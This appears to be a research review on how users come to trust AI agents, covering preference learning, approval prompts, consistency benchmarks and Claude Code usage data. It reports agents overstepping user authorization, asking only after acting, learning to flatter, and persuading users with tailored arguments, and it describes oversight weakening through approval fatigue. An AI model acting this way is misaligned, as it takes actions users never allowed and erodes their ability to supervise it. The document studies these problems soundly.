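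The 62 users gave nine kinds of reasons for their choices across 232 such moments. In one group of 19 moments that looked much the same to the agent, users gave eight of the nine kinds, from enjoying talking about their feelings to having no idea why they were doing it. Users chose the direction the agent would have taken only 45 percent of the time. If Dana keeps declining afternoon meetings, she may dislike them, or she may have a month of school pickups. Asking her would settle this, although people sometimes invent reasons for their behavior after the fact.

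Questions take up the user's time, whereas edits come free with ordinary work. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an early system that learned from them:

1. The system finds earlier documents similar to the new one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. It combines these into a short description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes a draft to match.
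3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are large, the system infers a preference that would explain them. If they are small, it keeps the description it used.

Researchers tested a method for learning a user's preferences on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. Compared with no learning, the best versions reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73 percent for emails. Methods that learned one general preference for every document did worse, and they increased the editing of summaries by 20 to 35 percent compared with no learning.

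The system often reduced editing without identifying exactly what the user wanted. The version whose emails needed the fewest edits picked the right preference out of four only 36 percent of the time. A partly correct description, such as "short and informal", may be enough to improve a draft.

The last step blurs preferences and tolerances because it treats a lightly edited draft as a success. Dana may leave a stiff phrase alone because fixing it isn't worth ten seconds. The assistant would then keep writing stiffly. Edits can also have nothing to do with taste. If she moves a meeting from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. because a client is busy, the assistant might conclude that she likes later meetings. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways of training models on edits and finds that none is always best, though a simple combination did best in two domains.

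### Approvals and refusals

Each answer to an approval prompt also gives an assistant evidence about when it needs to ask. Suppose Dana has approved 18 of 20 emails to colleagues and 3 of 6 to outsiders. The assistant stops asking when it estimates her chance of approving at 0.85 or more. With the uniform prior used earlier for counting error-free runs, it estimates that chance as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* approvals in *n* requests.

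| Recipients | Approved | Estimate | Does the assistant stop asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 18 of 20 | 19/22 = 0.86 | Yes |
| Outsiders | 3 of 6 | 4/8 = 0.50 | No |
| Everyone together | 21 of 26 | 22/28 = 0.79 | No |

Pooling the data hides the difference between the two groups. At first, Dana only gets some needless prompts about emails to colleagues. But if she approves 20 more of those emails, the pooled estimate rises to 42/48, or 0.88, and the assistant also stops asking about emails to outsiders, even though she refused half of them.

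Dividing the data more finely avoids this problem but leaves fewer cases in each group. If the three approved emails to outsiders all went to suppliers and the three refused ones all went to clients, the estimates would be 0.80 for suppliers and 0.20 for clients, each based on only three answers.

Even the estimate for colleagues is uncertain. There is a 37 percent chance that Dana's true approval rate is below 0.85, and one more refusal would lower the estimate to 0.83. The rule would also let the assistant stop asking after five approvals in a row. Requiring 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 0.85 would raise that to 18. Once the assistant stops asking, it gets no more refusals to learn from unless it still asks about a few randomly chosen emails.

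These figures are valid only if Dana reads the prompts. Suppose she read only 10 of the 20 emails to colleagues, approving eight and refusing two, and approved the other 10 unread. Only the emails she read are evidence of what she wants. Eight approvals out of 10 give an estimate of 0.75, so the assistant should still ask. The problem may grow as she comes to trust the assistant. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who checks an assistant's work less closely once it proves reliable. If Dana does the same, her later approvals will be weaker evidence than her early ones, but a simple count gives them equal weight.

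An approval also shows only that Dana wanted that email sent, not that she would have been happy for the assistant to send it without asking. This difference caused the students' delegation regret in the OpenClaw experiment. To learn what Dana would tolerate, an assistant would do better to ask, "Should I send emails like this without checking?"

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an imaginary assistant should share in various situations, then tested how well their system could predict the answers. It combined each person's past answers with those of people who had answered similarly, and predicted 85 percent of decisions correctly. With no history of the person's own permissions, it got 67 percent right, and a history of one to four requests added about 11 percentage points. Other people's choices could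 therefore give a new user's assistant a starting point.

At 85 percent accuracy, an assistant that made 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong. Some errors would only withhold something useful, but others would disclose data that Dana can't take back. Participants also often granted more or less permission than they should have, so a system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Some systems learn when to ask instead of what to share. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input.

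### Interruptions

If a user stops an AI assistant halfway through a job, the assistant has probably done something the user won't tolerate. But the user might also have stopped it because a meeting was starting or because they had changed their mind about the job. If the user doesn't stop it, they may be satisfied or may not be watching.

An assistant also has to learn when a person will welcome an interruption. In one test, Zhang and colleagues asked ten models, mostly small or older ones, to identify the moments when people had wanted help. The 15 participants had wanted help at 111 of 254 moments. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of wanted moments a model identifies with the share of its suggestions that are right. The best overall score was 70.5 percent, but a model that offered help every time would have scored 61 percent.

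The models were even worse at identifying why someone wanted help. The best model matched the person's own reason in 40 percent of the moments when they wanted help. If Dana's assistant judged moments this badly, she might turn off its suggestions in the first week, and it would no longer be able to learn which ones she liked.

### When each side models the other

Mutual theory of mind involves more than learning a list of preferences. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), drawing on work by Wang and Goel, describes it as a process in which the person and the AI each hold a theory of the other's mind and revise it based on the other's feedback. Dana would predict what the assistant will do, and the assistant would predict what she knows, intends and expects of it.

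In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in a cooking game based on *Overcooked*, in which a person and an agent prepare burgers in the same kitchen. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an old OpenAI model. Each of the 68 players worked with two versions of the agent, only one of which inferred the player's intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its plan.

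Modeling the player did not significantly change the team's best score. Among players who could exchange messages with the agent, the average was 165 with modeling and 164 without. But players agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it modeled them, a small to moderate effect. They also felt they understood the agent slightly better.

Players' feeling that the agent understood them had some basis, because they judged its understanding mainly by whether it complemented their actions and avoided repeating their work. The agent that modeled its partner also did a slightly larger share of the work. In an earlier test that paired the agents with a simple program that couldn't adapt, modeling the partner raised the average score from 116 to 136. Perhaps people adapted to either version of the agent well enough that its own adaptation added little.

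Messaging didn't help either, as teams that could send messages in both directions scored lowest and teams with no messages scored highest. Most players who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and many said it distracted them. Conversation is more disruptive in a fast game than in office work, so a question from the assistant would probably disrupt Dana less. The experiment also took only about 20 minutes, which left little time for either side to learn the other's habits.

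Later evidence on improving a model's ability to infer mental states is similar. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four techniques for this on two older models. All four had improved scores on standard tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about what the characters believe. None produced a statistically significant improvement in simulated conversations about mathematics, coding or document editing. Some did improve emotional support conversations, but often by too little for the 100 people in a separate user study to notice.

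*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that good collaboration requires each side to adapt to the other, whether or not the AI has a theory of mind. On this view, Dana's assistant needs to stop interrupting her before deadlines, and it doesn't matter whether it represents her as stressed. The experiments fit this argument, but they used old AI models and brief tasks, so they don't rule out that a better understanding of the user would help over months of work.

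### Flattery, persuasion and privacy

An assistant that learns from approval may learn to say what its user likes to hear. Tarvirdians and colleagues cite research in which flattering models made people less willing to consider other views and more confident in their own. Similarly, if Dana keeps deleting "I'm not sure about the time zone" because it annoys her, the assistant may learn to leave it out, and she would no longer know which invitations to check. Chen and colleagues write that users may like an expression of uncertainty less at the time even when it leads to better work later.

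Knowledge of a user can also make an assistant more persuasive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three about equally good stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for without regard to the person's first ranking. The AI tailored its arguments to some people's circumstances and values, and its manner of speaking to some people's personalities.

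When the AI tailored its arguments, 59 percent of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 percent when it didn't. Matching its style to their personality had no reliable effect. Neither kind of tailoring detectably changed how correct, trustworthy or likeable people found the AI, so a survey of Dana's trust would miss the change in her reliance. Since every ranking was defensible, the AI did not push people into clear mistakes, but the same method could presumably promote a worse option.

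Learning about a user also requires collecting data. The logs that raised the models' accuracy by 12 points in the daily-life study covered food, work, shopping, exercise and bedtime. Wu and colleagues warn that a malicious or compromised tool could steal what an agent has stored about its user. An assistant could reduce the risk by keeping only a conclusion, such as "ask before emailing clients", and deleting the messages it was based on, but nobody could then check whether the conclusion was right.

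Gao and colleagues' system stores preferences as plain descriptions, which a user could read and correct. Dana could remove an outdated note about early meetings or limit a permission to her colleagues. Being able to read and correct the descriptions would do less to protect her from persuasion. People in the stock experiment noticed that the AI had tailored its arguments and felt that it had influenced them, but they still moved toward its ranking.

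## Tests of how consistently AI agents behave and when they ask

What Dana learns about the assistant helps her only if it keeps behaving the same way. If it got the same Singapore invitation right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, she would have no rule to learn. She also needs to know which steps it will check with her before taking, because she can stop watching for those. Researchers run AI systems on the same tasks many times to test both how consistently they behave and when they ask.

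### Accuracy and reliability since 2024

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also did 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The original set had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

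Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They computed twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs end the same way, follow the same steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether accuracy holds up when the wording, tools or data formats change.
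- **Predictability**, in their sense of the word: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, such as charging the right amount, and how much harm results.

Their overall reliability score averages the first three. They report safety separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

They measure outcome consistency with the (2*p* − 1)² score described earlier, which is based on how much results vary between runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score. Success in 9 of 10 runs therefore scores 0.64, as does success in 1 of 10, while success in 5 of 10 scores 0.

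Running each task five times makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average a consistency score of 0.2 instead of 0, because five results can't split evenly and are often more lopsided than 3–2 by chance.

Over the two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability. In early results on GAIA, GPT-4 Turbo, one of the oldest models, had 20 percent accuracy and a reliability score of 75.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 71.5 percent accuracy and a reliability score of 81.6 percent. The final version of the study, which included newer models, found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

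Part of this contrast comes from how the score works. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it, so a weak agent can start with a high consistency score and have little room to improve. A better model that succeeds on that task half the time is more useful but less consistent. Dana might still find the weak agent easier to work with, because she would soon learn not to give it that task.

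Outcome consistency was low for all the models. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the first version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives scores between 30 and 75 percent. The team later corrected a mistake in the calculation described in that version, so the range is only a rough guide. Agents tended to take the same kinds of steps on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

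Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Dana's assistant might handle "move the call to 3" correctly and mishandle "push the call to 3". She could easily blame the mistake on the call rather than her wording, and learn the wrong rule about when the assistant fails.

Calibration and discrimination, two of the predictability measures, have developed differently. Calibration is the match between average confidence and average success, and it has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. If an assistant succeeded at 80 of 100 jobs and reported 80 percent confidence in every one, its calibration would be perfect, but Dana couldn't use those reports to work out which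 20 jobs to check.

She needs discrimination, which has improved less. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not usefully indicate which tasks they had failed, though a weak signal would be hard to detect with only 26 tasks. Confidence was somewhat more helpful on GAIA, but newer models were generally no better than older ones at this, and some were worse. A confidence score next to each of the assistant's jobs could therefore be right on average without saving her any checking.

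*New Paper* considers the objection that unpredictable errors stop mattering once they are rare enough. The researchers estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need to be 99.9 to 99.999 percent accurate, and they doubt that current methods will get there. Dana may not need that much accuracy. At twenty jobs a day, 99 percent accuracy means about one error a week, which she might accept for routine email but not for contracts. The researchers think each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the one before, so they expect slower progress than a straight-line projection, which would reach 100 percent reliability in three years.

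*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, urges the US standards agency to make repeated runs a basic requirement for evaluations, because a single successful run may only reflect luck.

### Newer models on simple questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested more recent models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then used the answers to calculate how often the model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each question correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all.

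| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times on the same question | Right 16 times across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best of the 18 models in the main comparison scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries and averaged 86 percent on whole families. Small differences in accuracy became large ones under the stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

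GPT-6.2 Astra was very consistent, getting nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 percent of the time, but it did so much more often.

Its errors could still be hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually erred on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Dana could watch the assistant handle three similar requests perfectly and have no reason to expect trouble with the fourth.

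Her own sense of what is easy would not help her much to predict where the models would fail either. The human testers did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest subjects. They were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did no better on questions that all four testers solved than on questions that one tester missed.

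Users could learn one broad pattern in the wrong answers, since about 73 percent came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or mistaking their position. Dana could therefore check whatever the assistant took from a photograph or chart and worry less about text. This would still miss some errors, since even the nine best models got only 83 to 97 percent of the text-only families entirely right.

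A user couldn't rely on the models to express doubt. When they got a question wrong, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives 39 percent of the time, Google's 14 percent and OpenAI's 7 percent, according to an AI judge. A second judge found less hedging. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so a hedge may not be a useful warning.

Consistency also depends on how much a model reasons before answering, a setting that users may not see. When the researchers reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning, its accuracy on single tries fell by about 3 points, to 94.9 percent, but the share of families it got entirely right fell by 18 points, to 74.3 percent. A company that lowered this setting to save money could make its assistant much less dependable without making it look much worse on any one job.

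These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and the test allows no tools and only one exchange per question. The standard is also harsh. All four human testers were right on only 86 of the 136 questions they tried from the final set (63 percent), though these were four different people, each answering once without a calculator.

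### Deciding when to ask

An agent that consistently does the right thing may still do it without asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models act or ask first in 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

The test includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios, with each pair designed to differ in only one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a folder. The agent can move a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Each model judged every scenario five times. The table shows how each change affected the share of trials in which a model chose to act, from the model with the largest fall to the one with the smallest fall or a slight rise.

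| Change within the pair | Change in how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user didn't ask for the action | −100 to −78.3 |
| The user can't undo the action | −63.3 to −16.7 |
| A mistake would cost more | −65.0 to 0 |
| Other people will see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 |

Every model was more cautious about actions it couldn't undo, as a user would hope. Whether other people would see an action made little difference. The students in the OpenClaw experiment reacted most strongly to an email that was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so it isn't clear whether they would have wanted an agent to be more cautious about visibility alone.

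Some of these effects are less certain than they look, because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally left out the flawed pairs, the effect of higher stakes fell from 41.7 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Each feature's 12 pairs also came from only three basic situations.

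There is no firm standard for when the models should have asked. Three computer science students labeled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. Individual models acted in 20 to 59 percent of the cases in which most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases in which most would have acted. Some of these mismatches reflect differences of opinion, and three students are too few to represent users in general.

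A model could also agree with the students often without responding to the details that mattered. Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on risky words and signs of missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with the students most, didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs about stakes.

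Some models were inconsistent about whether to ask. The share of scenarios in which a model gave the same answer all five times ranged from 53 to 94 percent, depending on the model. When Pochampally put the same question in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model acted shifted by up to 4 percentage points for the steadiest model and up to 52.5 for the least steady.

### From judging to acting

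Pochampally then had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40 percent to 6.7 percent.

This doesn't prove that the models ignored their own judgment. In the second test, they had to choose an action without seeing the proposed one, and the task didn't mention permission. A model that chose a safer action would have had less reason to ask. But in the scenarios where the actions could be compared, the models used the proposed tool 60 to 84 percent of the time, and two reviewers judged that about 95 percent of those calls did what the original proposal described. Safer choices therefore probably explain only part of the drop.

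This gives Dana another reason to test the assistant on a harmless file instead of asking it whether it would check with her before deleting a file.

Whether a model went ahead after a plain "yes" from the user also depended on what it had asked. When it had asked only for permission, it went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. It went ahead in 65 percent of cases when it had offered an alternative, and in 33 percent when it had asked about timing. If the assistant asks Dana, "Should I send this now or wait until Monday?", a quick "yes" could mean either.

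The models did far better with explicit rules. Three of them followed written policies in 97 to 100 percent of cases, and in the rest they asked unnecessary questions. Dana can therefore make an assistant more predictable by writing rules such as "always ask before permanently deleting a file".

AI developers have published guidelines for cases that a user's own rules don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, tells them to take special care with destructive actions, because stopping for confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to limit side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse. Such guidelines leave much to the model's judgment, so even a user who has read them can't be sure whether a particular action will trigger an approval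 prompt.

### Going beyond the instructions

Suppose Dana asks the assistant which emails she could delete, and it gives her a good list but has already deleted some of them. A test that scored only the list would count this as a success. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built AuthorizationBench to catch such behavior. They developed 286 simulated tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorized. An agent could complete each task within its authorization, but nothing blocked it from going beyond it.

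The test covered four models, each with two amounts of reasoning, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, and in about the same share of runs where they completed the task. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations.

The paper concludes that users can expect an agent to overstep in one of every five tasks they delegate. This overestimates the rate in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to tempt the agent. Some tasks had vague instructions, and in others the permitted method took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The benchmark is better for studying what makes overstepping more or less likely.

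Potential harm made little difference to how often agents overstepped. In 91 pairs of tasks, they did so 17.9 percent of the time when it would cause direct harm, such as to someone's safety, privacy or finances, and 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models in Pochampally's test usually became more cautious when judging a higher-stakes action, but the agents carrying out tasks here hardly did. The two tests used different tasks and mostly different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

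More reasoning made little difference overall to how often agents overstepped, which was 19.3 percent of the time at the low setting and 19.1 percent at the high one. The harness mattered more in some cases. At the high setting, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5 percent of runs in one harness and 17.8 percent in another. So what Dana learns about a model in one company's assistant may not hold in another that uses the same model.

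Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that asked overstepped less with every model and harness, but they didn't control which agents asked, so the tasks that prompted questions may also have been easier to get right. The simulated user was also unusually careful and refused every request to overstep, whereas Dana might approve some without reading them.

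Agents often asked too late. In 313 runs, an agent both overstepped and asked the user a question. In 68 percent of these, it asked only after it had first overstepped. An assistant that asks many questions can therefore give Dana the impression that it checks with her before acting when it doesn't.

One clean run by an agent is evidence that the next few runs of the same job will also go well. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination of model, reasoning setting and harness. Agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7 percent of single runs, and in all three runs 63.6 percent of the time. If each run had succeeded independently at the single-run rate, all three would have succeeded only about 43 percent of the time. When one run went well, the other two also went well in 84 percent of cases, and at least one of them went wrong in the other 16 percent.

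### Whether users could learn these patterns

None of these benchmarks measured users' trust, and a more consistent agent won't necessarily earn more of it. Benchmarks can repeat a task exactly, but Dana rarely gives the assistant the same job twice. If it mishandles one invitation in ten, she can't tell whether it would always have failed on that invitation or would have succeeded on another try. The difference affects how she should check its work, but may not affect how she feels about the assistant. In Swoopes and colleagues' small experiment, even people who saw ten different answers side by side didn't clearly trust the model less.

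Users also differ in what they consider a mistake. AuthorizationBench treats any action it designates as unauthorized as overstepping, even if the action does no harm. If an assistant archives messages it was only supposed to list, one user may be furious and another may be glad to have the job done. Dana therefore can't tell from an agent's score on such a test whether the agent will stay within what she would tolerate.

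Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by showing new users recorded runs of 20 jobs, done by either a consistent agent or an erratic one with the same accuracy. The users would then bet on which of the next 20 jobs the agent would get right and where it would stop to ask. If they bet no better on the consistent agent, its pattern of errors would be too hard to see to help them in the first weeks. If they bet better but didn't trust it more, predictability would be improving only their calibration.

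## Usage records, surveys and incident reports

Unlike the simulated users in those tests, real users have work of their own to lose, and companies that sell agents can record some of what these users let the agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch on auto-approve to let it work without asking.

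### How supervision changed with experience

Claude Code users in their first 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they used it more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

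Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust." If so, most of that trust accumulates after the period that concerns Dana. At one session per working day, she would need ten weeks to reach 50 sessions and about three years to reach 750. The starting figure is more relevant to early trust. People who had barely used the agent already let it act without asking in a fifth of their sessions, and their own experience with it can hardly explain that. Some may have used similar tools before, and others may just have disliked the prompts.

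Anthropic's explanation for both increases is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate with auto-approve and another without it, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent as auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 percent, people would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns with auto-approve and only 1 percent without it. That gap is possible, but experienced users probably also took on harder jobs that needed more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

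An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the users had already got enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting.

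### Drop-out, changing tasks and default settings

The average user could appear to become more trusting even if nobody changed. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second are still using the agent at 750 sessions, the auto-approve rate rises from 20 to 40 percent only because a larger share of the cautious users left.

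The heaviest users on Anthropic's curve were unusual. The sample consists of users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the start. Anthropic could check by comparing their early sessions with their later ones.

A later study gives some reason to take drop-out seriously. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Novices, meaning people whose transcripts suggested they knew little about the task, abandoned 19 percent of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Giving up on one session is different from giving up on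 the product, but people who struggle to get results are presumably less likely to come back for hundreds more sessions.

The work also changed over those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 percent. People may supervise these jobs differently for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, approving every step becomes impractical on complex tasks. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex.

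Skill is another possible explanation. In the later study, the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert in the task. The difference was smaller but persisted when Anthropic compared similar work of similar value. Someone who knows what the job requires can describe it well enough for the agent to keep working. As Dana gets better at giving instructions, the assistant may do more between her messages even if she doesn't trust it more.

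Default settings could produce a similar curve. A new user who was willing to let the agent run on the first day still had to find out that auto-approve existed. This probably delayed some people, but many took steps to avoid prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by that summer 62 percent of users had at some time either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

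People made these choices deliberately, so their reliance went beyond what the default allowed, but they may have acted out of trust or irritation. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers so that an automated check reviews actions and users see far fewer prompts. Since then, a session without manual approval may mean only that the user kept the default.

### Longer runs and better models

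The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that turn length would have jumped with each release if people were simply giving more capable models more freedom.

This rules out only the simplest version of the capability explanation. Many people wait to try a new model on a long job until a colleague reports that it works, and across thousands of users those delays would make a sudden increase look gradual. Anthropic was also improving the product daily. Among its own employees, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Performance and reliance rose together there, so either could have caused the other.

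The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users worked differently and that people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. A sudden loss of trust is an unlikely explanation. Similar changes in users and tasks could have lengthened the turns in the autumn.

Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But people have good reason to keep checking an agent that fails that often.

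Most actions in these records were easy to undo. Of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. At the same 0.8 percent rate, more than a quarter of sessions would include at least one irreversible action if irreversible actions were spread evenly across sessions, though they probably cluster in certain jobs.

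The low share is consistent with the idea that people rely on agents where errors do little harm, but to test that idea, Anthropic would have to compare how readily the same people auto-approve actions they can undo and actions they can't.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval prompts may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts at the time of that article and 97 percent by August 2026.

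A high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If 97 of 100 actions are harmless, a user who reads each prompt carefully should accept 97. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they were willing to refuse when they saw a reason. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command.

Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people read approval prompts. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

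Fatigue can explain only part of this, because testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands even before they had much time to get tired. Some of the later decline may also have occurred because people who click through prompts quickly see more of them, and so make up more of the later data. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Dana has with her own files. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, since it published the result while announcing that it would replace most prompts. Even so, correcting for these problems would have to raise the 13.6 percent figure a great deal before the supervision could be called reliable.

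The earlier rule for when to ask assumed that Dana would catch 70 or 30 percent of errors when asked. If she catches 13.6 percent, a prompt before an irreversible action still saves 1.4 minutes on average and takes half a minute to answer. At 5 percent, it saves only as much time as it takes to answer, so there is no net gain. Asking less often could therefore make her safer if she then read the remaining prompts.

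Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the automated check. Manual approval therefore did not always prevent such actions. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also not typical of all sessions.

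### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the number of prompts is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer." Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, so approving becomes a habit. They also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them worse at judging whether the agent has done it properly.

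In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine handles, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases that still need a person. If an AI assistant schedules every meeting for a year, its user may forget which clients refuse to share a call, and will be less likely to notice when the assistant puts two of them together.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could reinforce itself. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, agents will learn to write more such summaries, and users will examine them even less.

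Anthropic interprets its usage records more favorably. It takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users monitor the work instead of approving each step. On this view, effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

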